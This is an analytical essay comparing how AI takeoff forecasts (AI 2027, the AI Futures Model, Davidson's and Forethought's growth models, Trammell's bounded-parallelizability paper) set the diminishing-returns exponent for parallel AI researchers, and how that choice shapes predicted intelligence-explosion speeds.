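| Their ability | Median at a frontier company | Typical of a frontier company that has hired fast | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

SlowCorp has much less time to think than NormalCorp, fewer people and no outstanding ones. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would match all of SlowCorp's progress within a tenth of its own year. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers work fifty times as fast as people. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed progress up at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would progress far more slowly than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would hardly gain, has to explain why extra labour stops helping at today's speed and staffing.

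Greenblatt and Lifland make the rise in staff ten times larger than the fall, fiftyfold against fivefold, to allow for a penalty that gets heavier as companies grow. The exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 come from this difference. The comparison remains fair as long as the exponent above 4,000 employees is about 0.3 or higher. At 0.1, the fiftyfold increase would amount to a factor of only 1.5 instead of about 3, and AutomatedCorp would gain less from having more staff than SlowCorp lost from having fewer.

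A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argued that a thousand AI research groups might produce the same twenty insights fifty times over, and that the difficulty of managing them and combining their results grows faster than their number. The commenter thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one. Someone replied that the penalties might be severe, but that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also fifty times as fast and more capable. With a λ of 0.4, having fifty times as many workers is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in labour speed, much less than the fiftyfold gain in actual speed.

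The reply is right about the proportions, though the difference between 10 and 20 may still be due to λ. With α at 0.5, 50 times the speed and 50 times the copies make progress about 15 times as fast if λ is 0.4, and about 9 times as fast if λ is 0.1. Better researchers would raise both figures. Losing nearly all the benefit of extra copies is therefore enough to explain a disagreement of that size, but it would not make a large speedup negligible.

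A more damaging objection is that the comparison between SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp isn't symmetric. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and nobody knows how to use so many well. Another commenter argued that today's methods have adapted to today's ratio of people to chips, so a company suddenly given a different ratio would struggle for that reason alone. This makes SlowCorp look worse than a shortage of labour would, but gives AutomatedCorp no matching bonus. A fair comparison would use an industry that had always had SlowCorp's constraints, but the commenter could not picture one clearly enough to have an intuition about it.

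Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate part of this, noting that companies may already balance spending on labour and compute, so that losing labour hurts more than gaining it helps. For example, a wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow far less, but a hundred times as much water would add little. They doubt that this matters much, because the compute available for machine-learning research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without either one becoming useless. But researchers had more than a decade to adjust their methods to that growth.

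The guess of 20 is also lower than AI 2027's steps would give. With the exponents implied by the chain, fifty times the speed gives a factor of about 9.4, and fifty times the copies gives about 3.5. Multiplying these by the 2.5 for quality gives about 80. Greenblatt and Lifland assume no penalty for lack of diversity. Lifland worked on both pieces, which were published within about a month of each other. The gap between 20 and 80 suggests that intuition constrains these exponents only loosely.

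### The square root in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, AI Futures (2025), the group behind AI 2027, replaced the original forecast with a model that calculates the effect of AI labour from explicit equations. It combines the work done on different coding tasks into a total, L, and raises the total to a power of about 0.5:

effective coding labour = L^0.5

AI tools that help as much as doubling the engineering staff have the same effect as making everyone code about 1.4 times as fast. The AI Futures Model calls the factor of 2 the parallel uplift and the factor of 1.4 the serial uplift. Its median estimate of the parallel uplift at frontier companies at the start of 2026 was 1.8, which includes the extra staff needed to coordinate the extra engineers. The corresponding serial uplift is the square root of 1.8, about 1.34.

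The model next combines effective coding labour with experiment compute to get experiment throughput, X. With both inputs measured relative to a starting point,

X = [a × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

C is experiment compute, and a sets how much it matters compared with labour. Compute also has a penalty, so ten times the chips count as only 4.5 times the compute. If ρ were 0, the formula would have the same form as Forethought's. A negative ρ makes the inputs slightly worse substitutes for each other, so even unlimited coding labour raises throughput only to a ceiling.

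That ceiling is one of the model's most uncertain values, with a 90% range from 2 to 201 times the starting rate. If the ceiling is 20, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and λ = 0.5, thirty times the coding labour raises throughput by a factor of 1.8. That factor would be 1.4 with λ = 0.3 and 2.9 with no parallelization penalty. Keeping λ at 0.5 and varying the ceiling across its 90% range gives factors from 1.2 to 2.5. The exponent and the ceiling therefore contribute similar amounts of uncertainty.

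These gains are lower than AI 2027's factor of 3 and apply to a narrower kind of work. Progress in the AI Futures Model depends on throughput multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. A company's taste is the average over its researchers, with AIs replacing the people they surpass, so thirty copies of an AI researcher have the same taste as one. Extra copies write and run more code, but only better AIs improve the choice of experiments, whereas in AI 2027 much of the benefit of extra copies came from more thought about which experiments to run.

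AI Futures defend their emphasis on taste by arguing that the quality of research taste is a more natural unit of progress than the number of parallel workers. They expect coding automation to matter less as experiment compute becomes the constraint. In their simulations, the fastest takeoffs usually depend on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median parameters it doesn't, so if only taste were improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings do get faster in 38% of the simulations. λ therefore matters less later in a takeoff than in the years before coding is fully automated.

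Averaging probably understates the benefit of having more researchers. Someone choosing among thirty independent proposals can pick a better experiment than someone with only one, even if everyone who wrote them is equally skilled. Averaging also undervalues a few exceptional people who set the direction for everyone else. The model's developers had planned to try another aggregation method but ran out of time. A commenter on the slow-corporations argument suggested that pooling may not help much because researchers acquire taste mainly by running experiments, and copies that share a limited supply of experiments have little to teach each other.

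The model also leaves out the possibility that companies with vast numbers of AI researchers shift toward kinds of research that need less compute. Lifland gives this as one of his reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than the model predicts. If companies did shift, extra copies would add more research output than they would with today's mix of projects.

The model's announcement gives no specific justification for an exponent of 0.5. It says that only some parameters are based on empirical data and the others are intuitive guesses. The value is close to the 0.53 that follows from Jones and Williams's data on American industry and the 0.56 implied by AI 2027, but the agreement proves little because 0.5 is a guess and 0.56 is derived from one. The model also applies the same exponent to human engineers and AI copies. One of its developers has agreed that separate penalties would be better,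 since AIs might coordinate more efficiently.

Other forecasters use lower values. In a discussion of the AI Futures Model, one forecaster who had built a simpler model put the exponent that converts effective labour into serial uplift at roughly 0.1 to 0.3. A parallel uplift of 1.8 then becomes a serial uplift of 1.06 to 1.19, compared with 1.34 in the AI Futures Model. For a small increase in labour, the choice of exponent changes the result by perhaps 25%, and the available measurements of coding productivity are too imprecise to detect that. At thirty times the labour, an exponent of 0.1 gives a serial uplift of 1.4, while 0.5 gives 5.5.

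A later post by AI Futures adds uplift and company revenue as ways to estimate when AI will be able to take over all coding, and combines the results in a weighted mixture. Using uplift makes the exponent λ more important to the forecast's evidence, because engineers usually report their own productivity as a speedup, and a forecaster must choose a λ to convert that into extra engineers. A 1.34-fold speedup is equivalent to 1.8 times the staff at λ = 0.5, and to about 2.7 times at λ = 0.3.

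## The values in Forethought's and related growth models

AI 2027 began with a judgement about what thirty times as many researchers would achieve, so readers have to infer the exponent, λ. In growth models, the modeller chooses λ and uses equations from growth economics to calculate the speedup. The value of λ is therefore explicit, but modellers give very little reason for it.

### Davidson's 2023 model

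Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy in 2023, examines how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. His best guess was that AI able to automate every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) as AI able to automate 20%.

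Effective compute rises when companies spend more on training, when chips improve and when software improves. AI can speed up chip and software improvements by taking over research, and λ determines how much the extra research effort counts. At the default of 0.7, ten times the research effort counts as five times. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* put the model online, so anyone can adjust such settings and see how the forecast changes.

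Trent Kannegieter used this tool for the *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1, with everything else at the tool's best guesses, delayed full automation by five years. The delay depends on the other settings. A commenter found a delay of only two years with the tool's aggressive settings, which reach full automation in 2027, and three years with his own preferred settings. Kannegieter replied that the conservative settings produce a longer delay than the best guesses do.

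A delay of five years is short for such a large change in λ. With the lower λ, thirty times the research effort produces a 1.4-fold gain instead of a 10.8-fold one. But λ doesn't directly affect spending, so companies in the model can keep buying chips and training larger systems even when extra research achieves almost nothing. In a takeoff forecast that holds computing power fixed, such growth can't make up for a low λ.

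The evidence behind 0.7 is thin. According to Kannegieter, the tool's documentation refers to a 2020 study of machine learning by Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated a λ between 0.02 and 0.13. Besiroglu mentioned the average of 0.2 from Sequeira and Neves's meta-regression only to contrast it with his own result. At Besiroglu's values, thirty times as many researchers would do between 1.07 and 1.6 times as much effective research.

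Davidson attributes part of the apparent penalty to rising salaries and weaker recruits, but these would not fully explain why Besiroglu's estimates of λ are below 0.7. Even if Besiroglu's figures contained both distortions, with pay rising by half while spending quadrupled and newcomers 60% as productive as existing staff, his highest estimate would correspond to a true λ of about 0.26, which is twice the measured value but well below 0.7.

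Other forecasters have nevertheless used Davidson's exponent of 0.7. One estimated that the quality-adjusted workforce on language models was doubling every year, and used the exponent to convert this into a 1.6-fold annual rise in effective labour.

### Where the 0.6 comes from

Davidson and Tom Houlden consider a narrower question in a paper that Forethought published in August 2025. They hold computing power constant and model only software progress, starting when AI systems have fully taken over research. The model uses Jones's law for the growth of ideas, with a mix of thinking and experiments as the research input, and lowers λ to 0.6.

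They explain the value in a footnote to Forethought's paper, where they write that they know of no good evidence about this parameter and refer readers to the discussion in the 2023 tool. The tool's documentation cites Besiroglu, whose highest estimate is about a fifth of 0.6.

One reader objected that the paper offered no justification for its estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labour (λ), and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines long, and that the paper is long because he tried to estimate each input from several angles. That defence works for the other inputs, which have several estimates each, but not for λ, which the paper covers in one sentence.

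Forethought's simulations use the combined exponent p rather than λ itself. They draw p from a log-uniform distribution between 0.15 and 0.6, with a median of 0.3.

This range is generous at both ends. With α at 0.5, the highest p, 0.6, requires a λ of 1.2, which would mean that copies make each other more productive. About 13% of the draws have a p above 0.5 and so imply a λ above 1, unless thinking accounts for more than half of software progress. The lowest p, 0.15, corresponds to a λ of 0.3. The meta-regression's λ of 0.2 would give a p of 0.1, which no run of the simulation uses.

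### The first speedup

In Forethought's worked example, having thirty times the copies speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thirty times the speed adds a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Multiplied together, these make software progress about 15 times as fast.

The paper misprints the first exponent as α raised to the power λ instead of α times λ, which could mislead anyone who reuses the formula. The misprinted version would make the exponent 0.66, the gain from copies 9.4 and the total speedup 52. The printed answer of 2.8 is consistent with α times λ.

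AI 2027's factor of 21 for the same change is higher mostly because its estimated gain from speed is larger. The two estimates of the gain from copies, 2.8 and 3, are almost the same.

In this example, λ does not reduce the gain from speed, so the total gain is less sensitive to λ than the gain from copies alone. All the values below use α = 0.5.

| λ | Gain from 30 times the copies | Gain from copies and speed together |
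|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 21 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 30 |

Forethought's simulations use a median speedup of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, instead of the speedup of 15. Its other methods gave 10, 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose low values partly because weaker AI systems would have found the easiest improvements before full automation arrived.

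The formula gives a speedup of 8 with λ = 0.22, or with λ = 0.6 and a labour weight of 0.38. The top of the range, 32, is slightly more than the formula gives with no penalty. No value of λ can explain the bottom of the range, 2, because thirty times the speed alone makes progress 5.5 times as fast. A speedup of 2 requires a labour weight of about 0.2 or less. The uncertainty about the first speedup is therefore mostly about how far thinking can replace experiment compute, which is a separate question from the parallelization penalty.

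The simulations also draw the initial speedup independently of p. One run might combine a p of 0.15 with a speedup of 32, although the formula gives only about 9 for that p. Lowering p in the model's online tool changes how progress develops afterwards but not how fast it starts. If the initial speedup depended on p, a heavier parallelization penalty would slow both the start and later progress, and λ would matter more to the forecast than it does in the simulations.

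### What the exponent does next

After the first speedup, p affects how the pace changes as software improves. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the previous one, where r is the returns to research when only labour grows. Whether progress accelerates depends only on whether r is above 1, and p determines how quickly the pace changes.

At the median values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the last. The paper assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speedup shortens the first doubling to about eleven days. The second doubling is about nine hours shorter.

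Each doubling is shorter than the last by the same small proportion, so even infinitely many of them would take a finite time. The total is about 29 times the length of the first doubling, or eleven months. At that point, software becomes infinitely good in the equations. With a p of 0.15 this would take 22 months, and with a p of 0.6 it would take between five and six.

Real software has limits, so Forethought reduces r by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. The median ceiling is 44 doublings away, or eleven years of progress at recent rates. This assumption changes the result a lot. Starting from 1.2, r falls below 1 after seven or eight doublings, and progress slows from then on. The pace is never more than about 16% above where it started.

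The next table repeats this calculation for other values, using the same ceiling. It shows the peak pace of software progress as a multiple of the pace just after the first speedup.

| p | λ at α = 0.5 | Fastest pace if r starts at 1.2 | Fastest pace if r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.08 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.16 | 7.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.36 | 62 |

Forethought labels p "less important" than its other inputs. This is correct near the median r, where varying p across its whole range changes the peak by about a quarter. If r starts at 2.4, the same variation changes the peak by a factor of 22. An r of 2.4 is well within the paper's range of 0.4 to 3.6, and Davidson and Houlden put the median r at about 2.5 among cases in which progress accelerates.

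Across all the draws, they find a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years will. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires r to stay high for a long time, and p has the most effect in that case. A heavier parallelization penalty should therefore reduce the 18% by a larger proportion than the 57%.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that a finite-time explosion, in which growth approaches a vertical asymptote, is harder to achieve than recent models in the economic tradition suggest, because they neglect the time that one trip around the feedback loop takes. In the example above, software doubles in eleven days at the start and faster later, but training a new generation of AI systems can take months. Running more copies would do little to shorten a training run, whatever the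 value of λ.

### Two ways to be wrong about λ

The effect of a different λ on acceleration depends on whether r changes too. Forethought draws p and r separately, so changing λ does not change r. But r = λα/β, so one could equally hold β fixed and let r change with λ. The table compares the two approaches, using the paper's median values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 for the second.

| λ | Length of each doubling relative to the last, with r fixed at 1.2 | Length of each doubling relative to the last, with β fixed at 0.25 | r with β fixed |
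|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.983 | 1.072 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.960 | 0.933 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.841 | 2.0 |

Progress accelerates at every λ if r is held fixed, with λ changing only the rate of acceleration, but if β is held fixed, progress accelerates only when λ is above 0.5. At a λ of 0.3, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so the pace halves after ten doublings. At a λ of 1, the pace doubles after four doublings. The 0.5 threshold is close to the estimates, since the AI Futures Model uses a λ of 0.5 and Forethought uses 0.6, and no evidence can distinguish these values.

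The right approach depends on why λ might be different. Suppose better statistics showed that human researchers have a λ of 0.3 instead of 0.6. The historical record of software progress would not change, and that record measures the ratio r, not λ or β separately. It would therefore make sense to lower β along with λ and keep r fixed, which is in effect what Forethought does. Davidson and Houlden prefer to work with p and r because the available data bear on them more directly.

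Suppose instead that λ is 0.6 for people but 0.3 for copies of one model, because the copies share blind spots. The difficulty of finding the next software improvement does not depend on who is looking for it, so β would stay at 0.25. Then r would fall to 0.6 when AI systems replaced people, and progress would slow down after the first speedup. Conversely, easier coordination among copies might raise λ to 0.8 and r to 1.6.

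The second case matters most for a takeoff forecast because r comes from a record of human research. The simulations draw p independently of r, so they leave out this connection. Their range for r, threefold in each direction, is wide enough to cover much of the resulting error, but a reader who changes only p in the tool will not see that error.

### How much the record says about r

Forethought starts its estimate of r from Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments.

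| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer develop methods for ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The estimate nearly triples and then falls below its starting value, so whether it ends above or below 1 depends on judgements at every step. Two of those steps also involve the parallelization penalty or the labour weight.

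The adjustment for capability counts software as having doubled when a laboratory can run twice as many copies on the same chips, or when the copies improve in some other equally useful way. The number of copies an improvement is worth depends on p. At p = 0.3, an improvement that makes research 1.5 times as fast is worth nearly four times as many copies. At p = 0.15, it is worth about fifteen times as many. A heavier penalty therefore makes the same improvement in ability count as more doublings. This raises r, partly offsetting the reduction that a low λ causes when β is fixed.

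Davidson has since checked the conversion against AI 2027's survey about replacing typical researchers with the best ones. His parameters implied that ten times the effective training compute would make researchers' progress 4 times as fast, but he calculated 2.2 times from the survey. He concluded that he might have given improvements in ability too much weight, which would make r too high.

The adjustment for experiment compute reduces r from 4 to 3, but the model's own formula would suggest a bigger reduction. If α = 0.5 and experiment compute grew as fast as the number of researchers, half of past progress would have come from compute, and r would fall to 2. The remaining adjustments would then bring r to about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start.

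Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller reduction by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Laboratories have not been able to run more of these experiments as compute has grown, because the training runs have grown too. The argument is reasonable, but it also implies that thinking and experiments do not combine in the way the formula assumes.

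They do not adjust for the possibility that human recruits get weaker as a field grows. If recruits do get weaker, the starting value of 1.4 makes r too low for AI copies, because it is based on counting researchers. If newcomers were 60% as productive as existing staff, r for copies would be about 1.8 instead of 1.2.

### Related models

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, came out five months before the August paper and examined only whether progress would accelerate. It mainly compares the growth of AI software with the growth in research effort needed to sustain it, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. If software doubles more often than the number of researchers, the feedback loop is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

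For language models, Eth and Davidson found that training efficiency had doubled about every eight months and that the cost of running a model of a given ability had halved about every four. They used six months as a compromise. The comparison measures r, but as with all steady-growth data, any λ fits as long as β changes in proportion. It can therefore show that an explosion is plausible, but not how fast it would go. Estimating the speed requires p, so the August paper had to choose a λ despite having no good evidence for one.

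Whitfill and Wu's *Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labor in AI research* uses a similar equation for algorithmic improvement. The equation applies what they call a potential parallelization penalty to a single measure of effort that combines research compute and labour.

The size of the penalty hardly matters for their purposes. A company that wants as much research as possible from a fixed budget will split it between chips and researchers the same way whether λ is 0.3 or 0.9, because raising a total to a power does not change which split makes the total largest. Data on how companies divide their spending can therefore show how far one input replaces the other, but not the value of λ.

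Their mix also allows thinking and experiments to be better or worse substitutes than Forethought assumes. If they are worse substitutes, the labour weight falls as copies multiply, and p falls with it even though λ stays the same. The λ from such a model does not correspond to a single p, so multiplying it by 0.5 and comparing the result with Forethought's 0.3 would be a mistake.

### The models on one scale

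The published exponents run from 0.3 to 0.7, but they apply to different things. The table converts each to the combined exponent p, which describes how progress changes when a laboratory adds copies and keeps its experiment compute fixed. For Davidson's tool and the slow-corporations argument, the conversion uses Forethought's labour weight of 0.5.

| Model | Published exponent | What it applies to | Gain from 30 times the copies if one ignores the difference | Combined exponent p | Gain after conversion |
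|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 tool | 0.7 | The output of all hardware and software research | 10.8 | 0.35 | 3.3 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | 0.6 | All research input in the equations, copies only in the worked example | 7.7 | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| AI 2027 | 0.32, implied | The speed of software progress, with experiments already scarce | 3.0 | 0.32 | 3.0 |
| AI Futures Model | 0.5 | Total coding labour | 5.5 | about 0.17 | 1.8 |
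| Slow corporations, above 4,000 staff | 0.3 | The number of researchers and engineers | 2.8 | 0.15 | 1.7 |

The entry for the AI Futures Model is based on the assumption that unlimited coding labour could raise the rate of experiments twentyfold, the middle of the model's range. Other values in that range give a p between 0.05 and 0.27. The entry covers only coding, because extra copies in that model do not improve the choice of experiments.

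Conversion to p reduces the spread between the models from a factor of almost 4 to a factor of 2 and changes their order. AI 2027 and Forethought have nearly the same p (0.32 and 0.30), although AI 2027's published exponent makes its penalty look far heavier. The slow-corporations argument has nearly the same published exponent as AI 2027 but half the p.

The agreement between AI 2027 and Forethought is weak evidence that either is right, because Eli Lifland, who helped produce AI 2027's figure, gave feedback on Forethought's paper, and the paper uses AI 2027's 21-fold speedup as one of the checks on its own speedup. Forethought's footnote on λ leads to only one measurement specific to machine learning, Besiroglu's. With a labour weight of 0.5, his highest value gives a p of 0.065, so thirty times as many copies would make progress about 1.25 times as fast.

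## Whether one exponent can hold for very large numbers of copies

Forecasters disagree about the value of λ, but nearly all of their work, apart from the slow-corporations argument, keeps it constant. Each doubling of copies then speeds up research by the same proportion, without limit. The AI Futures Model caps the benefit of extra coding labour, but the cap comes from a shortage of experiments, and more chips would raise it.

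A constant exponent gives absurd results for very large numbers of copies. With Forethought's combined exponent of 0.3, a trillion times as many copies would fit a year of software progress into about two hours on the same chips. The formula must fail before that point, which matters for forecasts if it fails within the range they use.

### When agents run out of ideas to test

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas worth testing, and each agent picks one at random without knowing what the others picked. Some ideas are picked by several agents and others by none. On average, N agents test 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^N) different ideas.

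| Agents | Ideas covered | Exponent over the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | |
| 100 | 95 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | nearly all 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Agents in a small group rarely pick the same idea, so the exponent is close to 1. If a forecaster measured an exponent of 0.82 between 100 and 1,000 agents and assumed it would hold up to 10,000, they would predict that 10,000 agents cover 4,200 ideas, even though only 1,000 exist.

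Better coordination lets the laboratory cover its list of ideas with fewer agents, but it doesn't raise the maximum number of ideas covered. If a manager assigns each agent a different idea, the exponent is exactly 1 up to 1,000 agents and 0 after that. If all agents pick from the same 200 favourites, 100 agents cover 79 ideas and 1,000 cover 199, so the exponent over that range is 0.40, compared with 0.82 when they pick from the whole list. The laboratory can add to the list only by learning from earlier tests, which takes time.

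Some assumptions produce a constant exponent. Suppose that ideas never run out, that only the best one matters, and that an idea twice as good is always four times as rare. The quality of the best of N ideas then grows with the square root of N, so λ is 0.5 at any scale. But if the factor of four grows as ideas get better, for example because no new method can cut the cost of training below some minimum, the exponent falls as N grows.

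### Trammell's limit on usable researchers

Trammell makes a more general case against the constant exponent in his July 2026 article and the paper behind it, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D: Theory and Application to AI*. His starting point is the robot factory whose productivity no number of today's engineers could double in ten minutes. Jones's equation allows for diminishing returns, but it also implies that a large enough crowd could do it. Trammell therefore adds an input that he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide their work, coordinate it and put the results back together:

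effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, the amount that parallelization technology can use at once)

A simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to the factory at once would raise the limit. Trammell's example from AI is Anthropic's agent teams, which let a single project use more compute productively.

Suppose a laboratory's tools can support at most ten times its present workforce, and λ is 0.6 up to that limit. Ten times as many copies then multiply effective effort by 4.0. Thirty or three hundred times as many copies also multiply it by only 4.0, whereas the power law predicts 7.7 and 31, respectively.

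Trammell believes that parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough for researchers to be the scarcer input. If he is right, economists have estimated λ almost entirely from cases below the limit. Their data may accurately describe the slope below the limit without showing where the limit is, just as an experiment with 100 agents in the toy example would not show that the ideas run out at 1,000.

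Trammell expects a limit in AI research because experiments have serial steps and researchers need to coordinate. He also argues that no laboratory could have enough chips to replace thinking by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Just storing them with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers must therefore choose what to test, and they choose well by learning from earlier results.

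Trammell's limit would apply even if every copy were an excellent researcher, so it is different from a lack of ability. In an earlier interview published by Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a researcher there, said that OpenAI could not push algorithmic progress arbitrarily high by running a trillion copies of GPT-3. Trammell replied that this was a somewhat different case, because no number of GPT-3 copies can do AI research alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a similar point about people. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, but some number would if researchers differed only in how much they produce.

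### What the limit does to an intelligence explosion

Forecasters usually expect automated research to set off an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration, if software has historically grown faster than the research input behind it. Trammell adds a further condition, the speed at which better technology raises the limit on parallel work, and distinguishes three cases:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input. The usual result then holds.
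- It improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research input. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may then raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

Adding the limit to Forethought's equation roughly shows how much room each case has. Let θ (theta) be the number of times the limit doubles each time software doubles, which also doubles the AI labour on the same chips. Once the laboratory has more copies than it can use, each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(pθ) ÷ 2^β instead of the usual 2^p ÷ 2^β. The table uses Forethought's medians, p = 0.3 and β = 0.25.

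| θ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.966 | The usual explosion |
| 0.9 | 0.986 | A slower explosion |
| 0.83 | 1.000 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 1.072 | Progress slows down |

With θ at 0.9, and ignoring any ceiling on software, the equations reach infinity after about 2.3 years instead of eleven months. The slower explosion occurs only when θ is between 1/r and 1, where r is the returns to research. Forethought's r is barely above 1, so this range is narrow, from 0.83 to 1. If r were 2.4, the range would start at 0.42, so progress could still accelerate with a limit that rose less than half as fast as the workforce.

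The historical record is still useful, but mainly for ruling out an explosion. If software has grown more slowly than research input, both Trammell's model and the usual one predict no explosion in a laboratory with fixed inputs. If software has grown faster, the usual model predicts an explosion, while in Trammell's the outcome also depends on θ, which cannot be inferred from the record.

The argument applies to research, not production. A forum user who reposted Trammell's article pointed out that an economy in which robots build more robots could still grow explosively, because a second factory is worth as much as the first.

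### What could raise the limit

Trammell grants that AI researchers have several advantages, and the toy example illustrates what each could achieve. Copies that start with the same weights and context, and read the same logs, can avoid picking the same idea, which would raise the number of ideas that 1,000 agents test from 632 to nearly 1,000. Developers could also train copies to think differently, so that they test the full list instead of only the 200 shared favourites. A laboratory can make each of these large gains only once, and ten thousand agents would still have no more ideas to test than one thousand.

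Copies with better judgement can think of ideas that nobody had listed and recognise the good ones sooner. Trammell expects AI systems to improve at this much faster than people can. He also points out that AI systems, unlike human researchers, will presumably not leave to found a rival company, and that this has large benefits in some growth models.

In the interview, he went further and suggested that a constant exponent could be too pessimistic. He attributed much of the difficulty of parallel research to slow communication between human brains, which leaves each person with only a vague understanding of how their part fits into the whole. A developer could build larger minds instead of larger teams, such as one integrated mind four times the size in place of four employees, which would need no meetings between its parts. If slow communication has held research back, removing it could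 speed up progress more than the historical λ suggests.

This fits awkwardly with his later view that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. If communication has not been the main obstacle, improving it would not have helped much in the past, though it could help a great deal once researchers are abundant. Trammell seems to think that a constant exponent could be too optimistic or too pessimistic at large scale, and his article concentrates on the risk that it is too optimistic.

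The forum user who reposted the article expects that models will eventually share complex internal states directly rather than through text, and will keep learning as they work. The user thinks this would probably solve the coordination problem, though not soon, and that the time experiments take would then be the limit.

### Is a constant exponent good enough?

Trammell defended Jones's equation in the interview, calling it simple and insightful as long as nobody extrapolates too far beyond the data. Ho replied that forecasts about AI almost necessarily extrapolate a long way.

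Whether the defence succeeds depends on the forecast. For a single jump, such as thirty times the copies, a forecaster can choose a λ that already includes the effect of the limit. If a laboratory can use only ten times its workforce, as in the example, a λ of 0.41 gives the correct factor of 4.0 for a thirtyfold increase but is wrong for a threefold or three-hundredfold one. Ignoring the limit also produces a tolerable error for the thirtyfold jump. With experiment compute fixed and α at 0.5, progress speeds up 2.0 times with the limit and 2.8 times without it, a small difference next to Forethought's range of 2 to 32 for the first speedup.

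In Forethought's model, three years of progress at the recent pace is twelve doublings of software, or about 4,000 times the AI labour. Ten years of progress is forty doublings, or a trillion times the labour. Part of that increase would come from better copies rather than more copies, and the limit may restrain better copies less. But there are no data from any economy, laboratory or group of agents on an increase close to that size. The exponent is therefore least reliable in Forethought's most extreme outcomes, to which Forethought assigns an 18% chance.

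Tadepalli's model uses one constant λ. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Progress accelerates only if the returns to both are above 1. His central estimates of these returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

This result is more sensitive than most to a falling exponent. Both returns are proportional to λ, so if λ dropped 7% below its historical value and nothing else changed, the return to efficiency would fall below 1 and the explosion would stop. Tadepalli also defines an explosion by what happens as technology grows without bound, so a model with a limit on parallel work could match his for the first several doublings and still lead to the opposite conclusion.

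One alternative to assuming constant exponents is to measure how strongly progress responds to its inputs at each moment, as Cunningham, Althoff, Trammell and colleagues do in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the past year or so is 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup. They consider that speedup very likely an overestimate, and they think the true gain per point is below 15% but rising.

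They also describe how an acceleration can begin and then fade, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement in the same process raises overall efficiency by only 9%. A forecaster who measured the response during the first improvement and treated it as constant would expect a runaway process. Measuring repeatedly avoids this mistake, but it shows only how strong the loop is now, not how many more copies it would take to weaken it.

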